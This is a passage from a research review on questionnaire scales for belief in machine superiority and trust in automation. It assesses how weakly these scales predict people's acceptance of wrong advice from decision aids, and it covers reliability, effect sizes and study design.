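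The two subscales correlated at 0.23 in the Italian survey. Measurement error explains little of that weakness, because correcting for it (dividing 0.23 by the square root of the product of the two alphas) raises the estimated correlation to only about 0.30.

All seven items together had an alpha of 0.73, which looks acceptable. Seven items can reach that alpha with an average inter-item correlation of about 0.28, by the formula given earlier. A researcher who checked only the alpha could easily miss that the total score combines two largely separate beliefs.

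Combining the two scales into a total score can hide real relationships. In the Italian survey, people who knew more about finance had slightly higher expectations of automation (a correlation of 0.10) but were slightly less inclined to all-or-none thinking (−0.09). The correlation between financial knowledge and the total score was 0.01. The scales' relationships with commission errors could cancel out in the same way, especially after a visible failure, when high expectations might keep people following an aid while all-or-none thinking might make them abandon it.

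Carretta and colleagues also classed people as having a "strong" schema if their average across the two subscales was at least 3 out of 5. This gives the same label to someone who expects machines to work well and tolerates their mistakes (4 for high expectations, 2 for all-or-none thinking) and someone who expects less and treats any mistake as a breakdown (2 and 4). These two people would probably use a decision aid differently.

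Gibson, Capiola and colleagues tried to fix the reliability problem in *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* (2023). They kept the two factors, which they describe as high initial expectations and low forgiveness after a failure. In a first study, they wrote new items for both and used exploratory factor analysis, which looks for clusters among the answers without specifying them in advance. In a second study, they used confirmatory factor analysis to check whether new answers fitted that structure. Reliability was acceptable in both studies.

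The second study also tested how well the new and old scales predicted how trustworthy people considered a system, whether they intended to rely on it and whether they endorsed its use. The two scales performed about equally well. All three outcomes were self-reported, so they don't show whether people actually relied on the system.

The uPAS is more reliable than the older scale but predicted no better, which is unsurprising because the expected gain was small. Raising a subscale's reliability from 0.64 to 0.85, for example, would multiply its observed correlations by √(0.85/0.64), or about 1.15. A correlation of 0.20 would become 0.23, a difference that only a very large study could detect. The uPAS is a reasonable choice for a new study because its scores contain less noise, but there is no evidence yet that it predicts errors where the older scale does not.

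### Whether people expect machines to do better

The schema's name suggests that people generally expect machines to be nearly perfect. In its original version, people also expect more from machines than from humans. Recent experiments contradict this second claim when the human is an expert.

*Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three experiments with a total of 823 people. Participants made decisions about loans, medical X-rays or containers in a chemical plant after seeing a recommendation attributed to an AI, a conventional decision support system or a human expert. Half saw one obviously wrong recommendation, and the other half saw only correct ones. Participants reported the most trust in the human expert in all three experiments.

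| Task | Trust in human expert | Trust in AI | Trust in decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| X-rays | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical plant | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

The wrong recommendation generally lowered trust, but it did not lower trust in machines more than trust in the human. This goes against the schema's other prediction, that people forgive humans more readily. Participants also underestimated how reliable the advice was. In the X-ray task, their estimates averaged 77%, when the true reliability was 90% or 100%.

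The human's expertise seems to explain much of the difference from earlier research, which did not describe the human helper as an expert. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues tested this in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (2023), an online experiment with simulated X-rays. They presented the advice as coming from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was perfect at first, then included errors, then was perfect again. People trusted the expert most, the AI next and the novice least. Trust fell after the errors and then recovered, and people were about equally forgiving of all three sources.

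So people may rate a machine above one human and below another, and their preference can also change with their role. In the 2022 loan experiment, participants trusted the human expert most as an adviser, but said they would rather have a machine judge their own application. The researchers suggest that people look for expertise in an adviser and a lack of personal bias in a judge. The PAS would not capture this distinction, because its items refer to "automated systems" in general and specify neither the human alternative nor the person's role.

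These experiments compared groups and did not give anyone the PAS. They show that the average participant did not hold the schema as its originators described it, but some individuals may have. A questionnaire is meant to measure such individual differences, and it can do so if the people who take it differ enough.

The loan experiment also shows why trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. People trusted the human more than either machine, but the source of the advice made no detectable difference to how closely they followed it.

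### Evidence on following wrong advice

Almost everything known about what the PAS predicts concerns reported attitudes. The table lists the outcomes that researchers have compared with the two subscales.

| Study | Outcome | Subscale related to it |
|---|---|---|
| Original two studies (2015) | Fall in trust after errors | All-or-none thinking |
| Robot simulator and F-16 studies | Trust | High expectations |
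| Lyons and colleagues | Trust in a security robot | Both |
| Lyons and colleagues | Wanting such robots in use | High expectations |
| Bhat and colleagues | Pattern of trust over 100 recommendations | High expectations |
| Chung and Yang | Pattern of trust over 100 recommendations | High expectations |
| Carretta and colleagues | Expected performance of bank automation | High expectations |

The bank survey has the clearest result in the table, but its outcome measure was very similar to the predictor. One item on the scale is that automated systems rarely make mistakes, and one item in the outcome measure is that automated banking systems rarely make errors compared with bank employees. Each extra point on high expectations was associated with a 0.64-point higher outcome score, but much of that relation may come from asking nearly the same question twice.

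No study published up to 2026 appears to report how either subscale, in the original scale or the uPAS, relates to commission errors, in which people accept wrong advice. Chung and Yang's experiment comes closest because it recorded whether people checked the detector before acting.

Their participants had ten seconds at each site to keep a drifting circle on target with a joystick and report any person visible in four photographs. They could see only one task at a time, and switching took half a second. At the start of each trial the detector announced "Danger" or "Clear". Participants could check the photographs, or they could follow the detector blindly by reporting a threat after "Danger" or doing nothing after "Clear".

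The disbelievers followed blindly on 18% of trials, compared with 42% for the Bayesian decision makers and 40% for the oscillators. The disbelievers also had the lowest expectations, but this does not establish that high expectations lead people to follow an aid blindly, because the researchers formed the groups from trust ratings and did not report the correlation between expectations and blind following across individuals.

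A rough estimate from the published averages is that expectations and blind following have a correlation of about 0.07 across all 130 people. This assumes the two are related only through the differences between the three groups. They may also be related within each group, so the true correlation could be higher or lower. If it is 0.07, a study would need about 1,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, and a study of 130 people would have about a 12% chance.

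Even a strong correlation with blind following would not show whether the scales predict errors, because following the detector without checking was often sensible. For people with the least reliable detector, "Clear" was right 54 times out of 56 and "Danger" only 8 times out of 44. A participant who accepted every "Clear" and checked every "Danger" would have followed blindly on 56% of trials and made two errors. Another who did the reverse would have followed blindly on only 44% and made 36 errors. The single score for blind following does not show that the first participant used the detector well and the second used it very badly.

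The scores for finding threats don't clearly show that low expectations protected people from errors. Disbelievers averaged 402 points out of 500, compared with 387 for the Bayesian decision makers and 375 for the oscillators, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The scores also rewarded speed, so they are an imperfect measure of errors. The disbelievers' checking lowered their joystick score by about 130 points compared with the Bayesian decision makers, and left them with a lower total. In a job with similar competing demands, an employer who selected people with low expectations of automation might get more checking but worse overall performance.

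Chung and Yang also used high expectations and six other characteristics, including extraversion and neuroticism, to predict which group a person would belong to, but not whether that person would make errors. Their model was right 70% of the time, but guessing that everyone was a Bayesian decision maker would have been about as accurate, because 70% of participants were. Unlike that guess, the model correctly identified some of the disbelievers and oscillators.

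The experiment was also limited as a test of the hypothesis because hardly any participants seem to have believed in near-perfect machines. The average score for high expectations was about 1.8 out of 5, which on the usual five-point scale means that the typical participant disagreed with the items. Even the oscillators, who had the highest average, were close to "disagree". The experiment therefore mostly compared people with different degrees of doubt that automation is near-perfect. The Italian survey had an average of 3.0 on the same items, so samples can differ a great deal. A researcher who wants to know whether strong believers accept more wrong advice should check the spread of scores in a pilot survey and recruit enough people who agree with the items.

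## Propensity to trust machines: a reliable scale with a weaker link to behaviour

Most people in Chung and Yang's experiment disagreed that automation is nearly perfect, which left few strong believers to study. Questions about trust avoid this problem, because people can trust machines without thinking them perfect. The Propensity to Trust Machines scale has six items, including "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to" and a reverse-scored item about generally distrusting machines. Others cover finding it easy to trust machines and being willing to trust one you know little about. Hass (2019), in *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, gave the scale to about 350 students. They averaged 21.6 on a range from 6 to 30, or 3.6 per item on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 4.7. The typical student leaned towards trust, with room to score well above or below that.

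A scale for a lasting trait should also give a person roughly the same score each time. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) presents a newer short scale, developed from the answers of 669 people. A second study confirmed the scale's structure in a new sample and found that scores were stable when people took it again.

### Trusting machines without thinking them superior

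The 2024 paper defines propensity to trust as a general expectation that one can rely on a group, such as machines or other people, plus a general willingness to do so. Earlier models that the paper builds on separate beliefs about competence from beliefs about goodwill and honesty, and add a "trusting stance", a policy of trusting strangers by default, whatever one thinks of them.

Only the beliefs about competence resemble a belief in machine superiority, and even they involve no comparison with humans. The item about trusting machines until there is a reason for distrust is closer to a trusting stance. Someone might agree with it because trying a new tool is the quickest way to find out whether it works, while still expecting an experienced colleague to do better. Another might think machines are far more accurate than people but still check everything, including the machines.

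Some people are also trusting in general, and score high on trust in machines without preferring them to humans. A researcher could try to isolate the preference by measuring trust in people as well and subtracting one score from the other. If the two scores have equal spread, the reliability of the difference is

$$\text{reliability of difference} = \frac{\text{average reliability of the two scales} - r}{1 - r}$$

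where *r* is the correlation between them. Two scales with a reliability of 0.80 that correlate at 0.50 would produce a difference score with a reliability of only 0.60. Subtracting removes what the scales share but keeps the noise from both.

It is unclear how closely trust in people and trust in machines are related. Among Hass's students, trust in people had almost no correlation with propensity to trust machines (.06, 95% interval −.05 to .16). With a correlation that low, the difference score would have a reliability of about 0.79. But other research cited in the 2024 paper found that trust in humans predicted trust in automated technology.

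A researcher can enter both scores in the regression that predicts errors instead of subtracting one from the other. If errors rise with trust in machines and fall with trust in people, the comparison matters. If errors rise with trust in machines but don't depend on trust in people, a general willingness to trust machines explains the result just as well as a belief in their superiority.

### Whether naming the kind of system helps

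Two people answering a question about "machines" may have different ones in mind, such as a toaster and an autopilot. Psychologists have found that attitude questions predict behaviour better when both concern the same thing. Jessup and colleagues applied this to a six-item scale of propensity to trust technology by replacing the word "technology" with "automated agent".

In a test of the new wording, 55 people played an investment game with a small humanoid robot. The amount each person bet on the robot served as the measure of trusting behaviour. The adapted scale was more reliable than the original, and it was the only one of three questionnaires to predict both how trustworthy people considered the robot and how much they bet.

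That is encouraging, but it does not show that the adapted scale predicts better. With 55 people, a correlation of .30 is statistically significant (95% interval .04 to .52) and one of .20 is not (−.07 to .44), but the two intervals mostly overlap. The researchers would need to test the difference between the correlations directly, which takes a much larger sample. Betting on a robot in a game is also quite different from accepting a wrong answer from a decision aid.

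*Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* supports this with a broader comparison, in which trust in automated technology was more closely related to technology-related outcomes than trust in people was. Naming the general category of technology therefore seems to help, so a researcher studying diagnostic software could reasonably ask about "AI systems that assist with diagnosis" instead of machines.

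But wording can be too specific for screening. A question about one product measures attitudes to that product, and people who have never used it have little to base an answer on.

### From disposition to trust in one aid

In theory, people who score higher on propensity scales will trust a particular aid more, rely on it more as a result, and so make more errors when it is wrong.

The meaning of a trust score depends on when people answer the questions. Merritt and Ilgen showed in 2008 that the same six items captured dispositional trust when people answered them before using an aid, and history-based trust when they answered afterwards. The two sets of answers related differently to other measures.

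In Hass's second study, 244 students also answered the same six trust items before and after working through 100 images with an aid that was right 60% of the time. Their average score fell from 21.9 to 18.0. The two scores correlated at .35 (95% interval .23 to .45), so students' trust before the session accounted for only about 12% of the variation in their trust afterwards.

Disposition still predicts trust in a new aid to some extent. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave the adapted propensity scale to 17 US Army aviators before a flight-like computer task. Each extra point on the scale was associated with 1.38 more points on a trust checklist they completed after each trial. The 95% interval is about 0.02 to 2.74, so the relation could be substantial or close to zero.

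*In Automation We Trust?*, a larger study by Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, examined trust when a human and a machine disagree. Such disagreements can be deadly. In 2002 two aircraft collided after one crew followed its automated system's instruction to descend, while the other ignored its system's instruction to climb and descended on an air traffic controller's orders. The researchers asked 126 students to choose the safest route for a military convoy when a computerised map favoured one route and an intelligence officer, on video, recommended another.

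Students with higher dispositional trust reported more trust in the map (standardised coefficient .33, 95% interval roughly .17 to .49) and in the officer, where the coefficient was larger (.50, roughly .35 to .65). Each coefficient is the change in trust, in standard deviations, per standard deviation of dispositional trust, after allowing for workload and perceived risk. However, the dispositional scale had items about people, such as "I believe in human goodness". The study therefore suggests that trusting people also trust machines somewhat more, but it cannot show what a belief in machine superiority does. Pearson and colleagues also did not analyse whose route the students chose, and each student made only one decision, which would have left little to score.

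Disposition may also affect how trust changes. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), 225 people used an aid of varying reliability to search 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons. People who expected automation to be trustworthy adjusted their trust more when the aid's reliability rose or fell.

The perfect automation schema predicts a steep fall in trust after errors, but not obviously a steeper rise when the aid improves. A simpler reading is that people with high expectations paid more attention to what the aid's performance implied about the aid. The experimenters could remove the difference between the groups by changing what people thought caused the errors. Attributing errors to something outside the aid seems to help people learn when the aid is reliable and when it isn't.

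The expectation in that experiment was that automation is trustworthy, which is much closer to propensity than to a belief that machines outperform humans. The experiment measured trust, not errors. If people acted on their trust, those with high expectations would accept more wrong advice than others while the aid was good and rarely wrong, but less while it was poor and often wrong. A person with a high propensity score could then make fewer errors than a more sceptical colleague.

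### From trust to use of the aid

The students in Hass's second study looked at 100 photographs of skin and chose, for each one, whether to decide themselves if it showed cancer or leave the decision to the aid. They saw the correct answer after every image. On average they left a little more than a third of the images to the aid. The table gives the correlation between several trust measures and how often students used the aid, with 95% intervals calculated from the sample size.

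| Measure | Correlation with use | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in other people | .09 | −.04 to .21 |
| General trust in automation (a 12-item checklist) | .06 | −.07 to .18 |
| Trust items from a complacency-potential scale | .16 | .04 to .28 |
| Six trust items, before the main task | .14 | .02 to .26 |
| The same six items, after the task | .62 | .54 to .70 |

The most important result is the contrast between the last two rows. Trust measured after the task was strongly related to use, but students gave those answers just after using or avoiding the aid on 100 images. Trust measured before the task accounted for about 2% of the variation in use.

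Even the .14 may not reflect a disposition to trust machines. Hass sometimes calls the measure a propensity scale, but students answered it after five practice images, and its sample items ask about "the automation" they were using. The table's clearest measure of disposition is the set of items from the complacency-potential scale, which asks about trusting machines in situations such as surgery and flying. That set predicted behaviour about as well as the six items, which counts somewhat against the idea that more specific questions predict better.

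The null result for the 12-item checklist deserves little weight. The checklist correlated with those complacency-scale items at .42 in Hass's first study but at .00 in the second. Chance is very unlikely to produce a drop that large between two samples of similar students. One possible cause is a scoring error. The checklist mixes items about trust with items about distrust, which cancel out unless the distrust items are reverse-scored.

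Noise is a poor explanation of the weak link for the other measures. If every student had been equally inclined to use the aid, chance would have given their rates of use over 100 images a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, but the actual figure was 30. The students differed greatly in how often they used the aid, yet questionnaires completed before the task barely predicted who would use it.

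The thesis concludes that user characteristics predicted trust but not use, which is true of the personality traits it measured but not quite true of trust itself. One of those traits, a sense of control over one's own life, correlated at .19 with trust before the task and at .06 with use. Two of the trust measures did predict use, but only weakly. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on the pre-task items used the aid on about four more images out of 100.

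Hass also reports that confidence in the aid fully explained the link between earlier trust and use. But students rated their confidence after the task, so using the aid may have made them more confident in it, rather than confidence leading them to use it.

Ranes and colleagues found that neither the aviators' propensity scores nor their trust in the system predicted how long they left the automation on, how often they switched it on unprompted or how often they accepted an on-screen offer to do so. But with only 17 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a relation only if the correlation was about .63 or higher, which is far stronger than anyone should expect.

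The aviators' task mattered much more. They switched the automation on unprompted in 87% of trials for managing resources and 75% for tracking a target, compared with 37% for communications and 35% for monitoring the system. They were also more likely to accept an offer of automation when they felt busier. In a job with varied tasks, the work schedule would be a better predictor of who will rely on an aid than a propensity score.

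Trust can still affect reliance, even when a person's general disposition is a poor guide to how much they will come to trust a given aid. Drzakowski (2005), in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, experimentally varied how much 253 students trusted an automatic luggage screener, and more trust led them to use it more. Because the experiment changed trust first, this is better evidence that trust affects use than a correlation with trust measured afterwards. The students' conscientiousness and extraversion had no significant effect.

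The relation may also depend on who else is giving advice. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues (2015) gave people doing an X-ray screening task simultaneous, conflicting advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many people ignored both. Among those who used advice, people who liked the automation better than the human came to rely on it more during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither relative liking nor relative trust was significantly related to reliance.

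This is the only one of these experiments that examined whether people's attitudes to a machine and a human were related to whose advice they followed, so it is especially relevant to beliefs about superiority. Preferring the machine made some difference early on, but the attitude that mattered was liking, and someone may like a machine's advice without thinking it more accurate.

A meta-analysis could combine such results to estimate how strongly trust predicts reliance. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) instead estimated what makes people trust automation, using 30 studies for comparisons between groups and 16 for correlations. Its figures are therefore not suitable for planning a study of reliance or errors.

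### From use to errors

Hass's experiment measured general use and is unsuitable for studying commission errors, because the students chose whether to use the aid before seeing its answer and so could not recognise wrong advice and reject it. A student who handed over 37 images would get about 15 wrong diagnoses from the aid on average. Students in the first study, who judged the same photographs unaided, were right 59% of the time, which also works out to about 15 mistakes in 37. Using the aid more would therefore have added almost no mistakes.

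Mishra and colleagues showed people wrong advice in their used-car experiment, but they related propensity only to overall accuracy. Their null result therefore doesn't settle whether people with high propensity scores made more commission errors.

Recent research on AI has often given little attention to disposition. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which propensity to trust did not predict reliance on AI assistance, and proposes measuring trust after each decision instead. When trust is high at that point, people should be more likely to accept wrong advice on the next problem, and when it is low, they should be more likely to reject right advice. Each rating comes before the decision it is meant to predict, which avoids the worst problem with trust ratings taken at the end of a session. But an employer can't use this method to assess people before they have used the aid.

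*The Decision to Verify* (2026), reviewing earlier research on conversational AI, describes trust as a predictor of reliance and therefore of overreliance. This inference is reasonable if people who trust an aid follow more of its advice, both good and bad. It fails if they are also better at spotting bad advice, or if they lose trust faster when the aid gets worse, as people with high expectations did in the luggage experiment.

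The best evidence that attitudes affect errors is still the annotation experiment with 2,784 people, in which those with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer wrong suggestions. The experiment measured the relevant errors, but its predictor was attitude to AI, which is narrower than propensity to trust machines, so it does not show that the broader scale would have predicted the same errors.

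There is also an arithmetical reason to expect a weak relation. If disposition affects errors only through trust and then reliance, the correlation between the two ends of the chain is the product of the correlations along it. Suppose disposition correlates .40 with trust in the aid, trust correlates .30 with reliance, and reliance correlates .60 with accepting wrong advice. Disposition and errors would then correlate at

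$$0.40 \times 0.30 \times 0.60 = 0.072$$

and a study would need about 1,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting the relation. If trust and reliance correlated at only .14, as in Hass's pre-task measure, the result would be about .03, and the study would need nearly 7,000 people. These figures leave out noise in the error scores, which would raise both numbers.

The calculation would underestimate the link between propensity and errors if propensity also affected errors directly. Someone who tends to trust machines might check an answer less carefully without reporting more trust in the particular aid. To test this, a researcher can measure propensity some days before the task, ask about trust in the aid after a few trials, and score the remaining trials with right and wrong advice separately. If propensity still predicts acceptance of wrong advice after controlling for trust in the aid,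 there is probably a direct effect.

A null result from such a study is weak evidence unless the sample is large. With 200 people, an observed correlation of zero between propensity and errors has a 95% confidence interval from about −.14 to .14. That would rule out a correlation strong enough to be useful for judging individuals, but not the weak one that the chain implies.

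## Machine-heuristic endorsement: from judging credibility to accepting errors

Unlike propensity scales, machine-heuristic scales include the comparison with humans that a belief in machine superiority involves. *Are you aware of what you are watching?* (2022), a study of video recommendations, used the item "Machines are more objective than human when performing a task." A person can agree with this and still think machines make plenty of mistakes, whereas the high-expectations items of the perfect automation schema compare machines with perfection.

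These scales come closest in wording to the belief in machine superiority that the hypothesis describes. But communication researchers developed the idea of a machine heuristic to explain why people believe what they read online, so most of the evidence is about how credible people find a message. Very little of it is about whether people follow a decision aid's wrong advice.

### Holding the rule and using it

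Sundar (2008) proposed the mechanism in *The MAIN Model*, a chapter on how young people judge online information. When readers notice a cue that a machine is the source, such as a note that a computer selected a news story, it brings to mind the rule of thumb that machines choose objectively and have no ideology. This rule makes the story seem more credible, often without the reader realising why.

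The evidence at that point was thin. Sundar and Nass had shown people identical news stories and told them that news editors, a computer, other users or they themselves had chosen the stories. People rated the stories higher in quality when they thought a computer had chosen them than when they thought editors had. Sundar suggested that the machine heuristic was probably the reason, but the ratings did not show that anyone held such a rule. People also liked the stories best when other users had supposedly chosen them, so they did not prefer the machine to humans in general.

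According to Sundar, people use a mental rule such as the machine heuristic only if the cue is present when they make the judgement, the rule comes to mind easily and it is relevant to the judgement. A questionnaire about machines mainly measures how easily the rule comes to mind, but the belief can cause an error only when all three conditions are met. Suppose strong believers make 100 decisions with wrong advice. In 80 of them, they notice that a machine produced the advice. The rule comes to mind in 40 of those 80, and it seems relevant in 30 of those 40. The belief can then affect only those 30 decisions, and some of them would have been errors anyway.

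People can use the machine heuristic and still check the evidence. Sundar argues that a heuristic can settle a judgement at once or only influence a closer look at the content. Someone who strongly believes in machine superiority might examine the evidence for as long as anyone else and still lean towards the machine's answer, so a researcher who measures only checking could miss the belief's effect.

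Sundar expected a human-like appearance to weaken the machine heuristic and trigger a different one, which leads people to treat the computer as a social partner. Belief in machine superiority might therefore predict errors better with a plain alarm than with a chatty assistant.

*When the source is a bot*, an interview study of people who looked for information with Bing-Chat and with Google, suggests the opposite. A dozen participants explained their trust in Bing-Chat in ways the researchers classed as the machine heuristic, and the researchers saw no sign of it when people used Google. One participant said of the chatbot, "It never occurred to me to go into the sources it gave". But the researchers inferred the heuristic from such remarks, so the interviews cannot show that people who held it more strongly checked less.

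### The disclosure experiment

If the mechanism is right, holding the rule should make a difference only when the source is a machine. Sundar and Kim (2019) ran the clearest test of this in *Machine Heuristic*. They had 160 people find and buy a plane ticket through a chat agent, which was presented as either a machine or a human. The agent asked for credit card details, and participants reported whether they intended to give them. Five statements measured how strongly participants believed that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans.

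Strong believers were more likely than weak believers to disclose their details to the machine, but the two groups did not differ in what they would disclose to the human. Sundar adds in Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* that the kind of agent made no difference to people without the belief.

This pattern counts against a simpler explanation, that people who think well of machines are just more trusting or more careless with their data. Such people would have disclosed more to the human agent as well. A researcher could use the same design for commission errors by giving everyone identical wrong advice, with a machine label for half of them and a human label for the rest, and fitting

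$$\text{acceptance} = a + b\,(\text{belief}) + c\,(\text{machine}) + d\,(\text{belief} \times \text{machine})$$

where *machine* is 1 for the machine label and 0 for the human label. The relation between belief and accepting wrong advice is then *b* when the advice seems to come from a human and *b* + *d* when it seems to come from a machine. If the rule causes the errors, *b* should be near zero and *d* should be positive. If strong believers simply accept more advice from anyone, *b* should be positive and *d* near zero.

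Comparing AI and human labels can mislead when researchers don't measure participants' belief in machine superiority. On average, the physicians in Sánchez's review did about equally badly with wrong advice labelled as coming from an "AI system" or a "human expert". But strong believers might have done worse with the AI label and sceptics worse with the human one, and the two effects would have cancelled out.

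Sundar and Kim listed "automation bias" among their paper's keywords, but their experiment did not measure it. Giving a card number is a normal part of buying a ticket, so participants who agreed to do so had not made an error. The experiment also measured intentions rather than actions, and the belief concerned security. Someone may believe that a machine will keep their card number private without believing that it can read X-rays accurately.

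The sample was small for testing an interaction. With 80 people per agent, a simple comparison of correlations has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the belief correlates at about .42 with disclosure to the machine and at zero with disclosure to the human. When a study of this size finds a significant interaction, the true effect is often smaller than the estimate.

### Seven items and six sets of labels

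Early measures of the heuristic were short and sometimes unreliable. The video study, *Are you aware of what you are watching?*, used three items: that machines are more objective than humans, make better ethical decisions and do not harm others. Their alpha was 0.56, which implies an average correlation between items of only about .30. People with high scores had a more negative attitude to the recommendations, the opposite of what the heuristic predicts. This result is hard to interpret with such a noisy measure, since believing that machines are objective may be quite different from believing that they are ethical.

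Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a longer scale through three surveys with a total of 1,129 people. They drew items from their definition of the concept and from 270 people's answers to open-ended questions. They then ran an exploratory factor analysis on responses from 448 people and a confirmatory factor analysis on responses from another 411. The result was seven items that measure how strongly a person holds the rule, plus six sets of labels that people apply to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

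Researchers can treat a concept as the cause of its measures, which makes the measures reflective, or treat the measures as causes of the concept, which makes them formative (Edwards, 2011). Yang and Sundar's seven items are reflective measures of the belief, while the six sets of labels are formative. Someone whose belief in machines grows stronger should agree more with all seven items, so the items should correlate.

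The labels are formative indicators, meaning that together they make up the belief. Social status is the usual example of such a concept. Income, education and occupation all contribute to it, but a person who loses their job does not become less educated. Similarly, a person may come to see machines as more expert without seeing them as fairer.

A low alpha is a fault in a set of reflective items, but formative indicators need not correlate. A researcher who dropped the label "fair" because it correlated weakly with the others would remove part of the belief and gain nothing. Muñoz (2025), in *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires*, warns that researchers often check formative indicators with methods meant for reflective ones, which risks misleading findings.

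Adding up the labels would also be a mistake, because not all of them are favourable to machines. "Rigid" could mean that a machine applies the same rules to everyone, or that it cannot cope with an unusual case. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2022) distinguish a positive machine heuristic (machines are more accurate and precise than humans) from a negative one (machines cannot make nuanced subjective judgements). Some people may hold both and apply whichever suits the task.

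The labels could also predict different errors. Someone who thinks machines are expert but not especially fair seems more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, while someone who thinks they are fair but not especially expert seems more likely to overlook bias in an algorithm that scores job applicants. If the labels were combined into a single measure, the two people could get the same score. For hiring or lending, a researcher might also consider the scale from *Development and validation of the Attitudes Toward Algorithms Scale* (Bock and Rosenthal-von der Pütten, 2025), which was designed to assess beliefs about the objectivity, ethicality and performance of decision-making algorithms.

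Yang and Sundar describe their scale as validated, and the structure they found in the second survey did hold up in the third. But all three studies were surveys of what people think about machines, so they don't show whether high scorers accept more wrong advice.

### Believing accurate and inaccurate claims

Commission errors involve accepting something false, so the most relevant credibility experiments are those that include false claims. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a tweet that made either an accurate or an inaccurate factual claim, from the account of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Participants rated the source's credibility and the tweet's objectivity, bias and accuracy.

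People who endorsed the machine heuristic more strongly gave higher ratings for credibility, objectivity and accuracy, and lower ratings for bias. Ratings of human and AI accounts did not differ significantly in the full sample. In an analysis the researchers added afterwards, only strong endorsers rated the two kinds of account differently. That fits the interaction in the disclosure experiment, though an added analysis is weaker evidence than a planned one.

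The relation between endorsement and perceived accuracy combines accurate and inaccurate claims, so it does not show that endorsers were easier to mislead. The invented ratings below, on a seven-point scale, show two ways the same overall relation could arise.

| | Accurate claim | Inaccurate claim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak endorsers | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Strong endorsers who rate everything higher | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
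| Strong endorsers who believe only the inaccurate claims more | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Strong endorsers average 4.5 in both the second and third rows. In the second row they distinguish true from false claims as well as anyone else but give higher ratings, while in the third they cannot tell the two apart. To separate these possibilities, a researcher has to test whether the relation between endorsement and perceived accuracy is stronger for inaccurate claims.

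The experiment was too small to test this well for AI accounts. If the four groups were equal in size, only about 58 people saw an inaccurate claim from an AI account, the one combination that resembles wrong advice from a decision aid. A sample of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about .36 or higher.

A much larger pair of experiments scored true and false items separately. Longoni, Pennycook and colleagues (2022) asked 4,034 Americans, in representative samples, to judge news headlines written by AI or by humans. People were more likely to reject headlines written by AI, whether the headlines were true or false. The AI label therefore made people warier in general, so they missed some true information but also avoided some false information. An average credibility score would have shown only that people believed the AI headlines less. The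 experiments compared labels and did not test whether people who endorse the machine heuristic react differently.

Triggering the machine heuristic does not guarantee a favourable judgement either. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, found among 291 US adults that trust in a fact-checker depended on how far the interface triggered the positive machine heuristic. But in an experiment with 480 people, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, found that AI fact-checks evoked a stronger machine heuristic than human ones and still got lower quality ratings. People may think a machine is more objective than a human but worse at fact-checking.

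Even separate ratings of false claims are only a rough stand-in for commission errors. Someone reading a tweet may have little to go on apart from its source, while a radiologist has the image and years of training, so beliefs about the source should carry less weight in the radiologist's judgment. Ratings also don't show what people would do with a claim. Two people might both rate a false claim at 5 out of 7, but one might act on it while the other looks it up. In the loan experiment by Rieger and colleagues, differences in trust were not matched by differences in how closely people followed the advice. If endorsement predicts belief in false claims, it is worth testing whether it also predicts commission errors, but we can't assume the relation would be equally strong.

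### Following a decision aid's wrong advice

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether machine-heuristic endorsement predicts whether people follow a decision aid's wrong advice. Experiments that score responses to wrong advice have tended to use other questionnaires. Mishra and colleagues, for example, measured propensity to trust.

The nearest result comes from an experiment in which the AI was right. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and asked each to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. A chatbot then argued against it over three rounds. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought it was a person. In the AI-label group of about 185 people, those who scored higher on an adapted version of Yang and Sundar's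 seven items changed their minds more. The correlation was .33 (95% interval roughly .19 to .45), so the scores accounted for about 11% of the variation in how much people changed their minds.

That is larger than the correlations between earlier trust and use of an aid in Hass's experiment, but there are two reasons not to treat it as a forecast of errors. First, participants answered the seven items after the conversation. One adapted item was "AI is better than humans at discussing my beliefs", and someone the chatbot had just persuaded would naturally agree with it. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that the persuasion may have led to the belief. Second, the seven answers were nearly interchangeable, with an alpha of 0.97 and an implied average correlation of about 0.82, as might happen if they all expressed a single reaction to the conversation.

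The other reason is that people who changed their minds were accepting a correction. Endorsers should also accept more false claims from an AI if they are more open to whatever it tells them, but not if they are more open only to good arguments. Researchers could test which explanation is right by having the chatbot argue for true claims with some participants and false claims with others.

The label had the opposite effect from what the researchers expected. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 when people knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a person. People also considered the supposed human more neutral. Yet within the AI-label group, people who endorsed the machine heuristic more strongly tended to see the chatbot as more neutral (a correlation of .51), so the average effect of the label hid differences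 between people.

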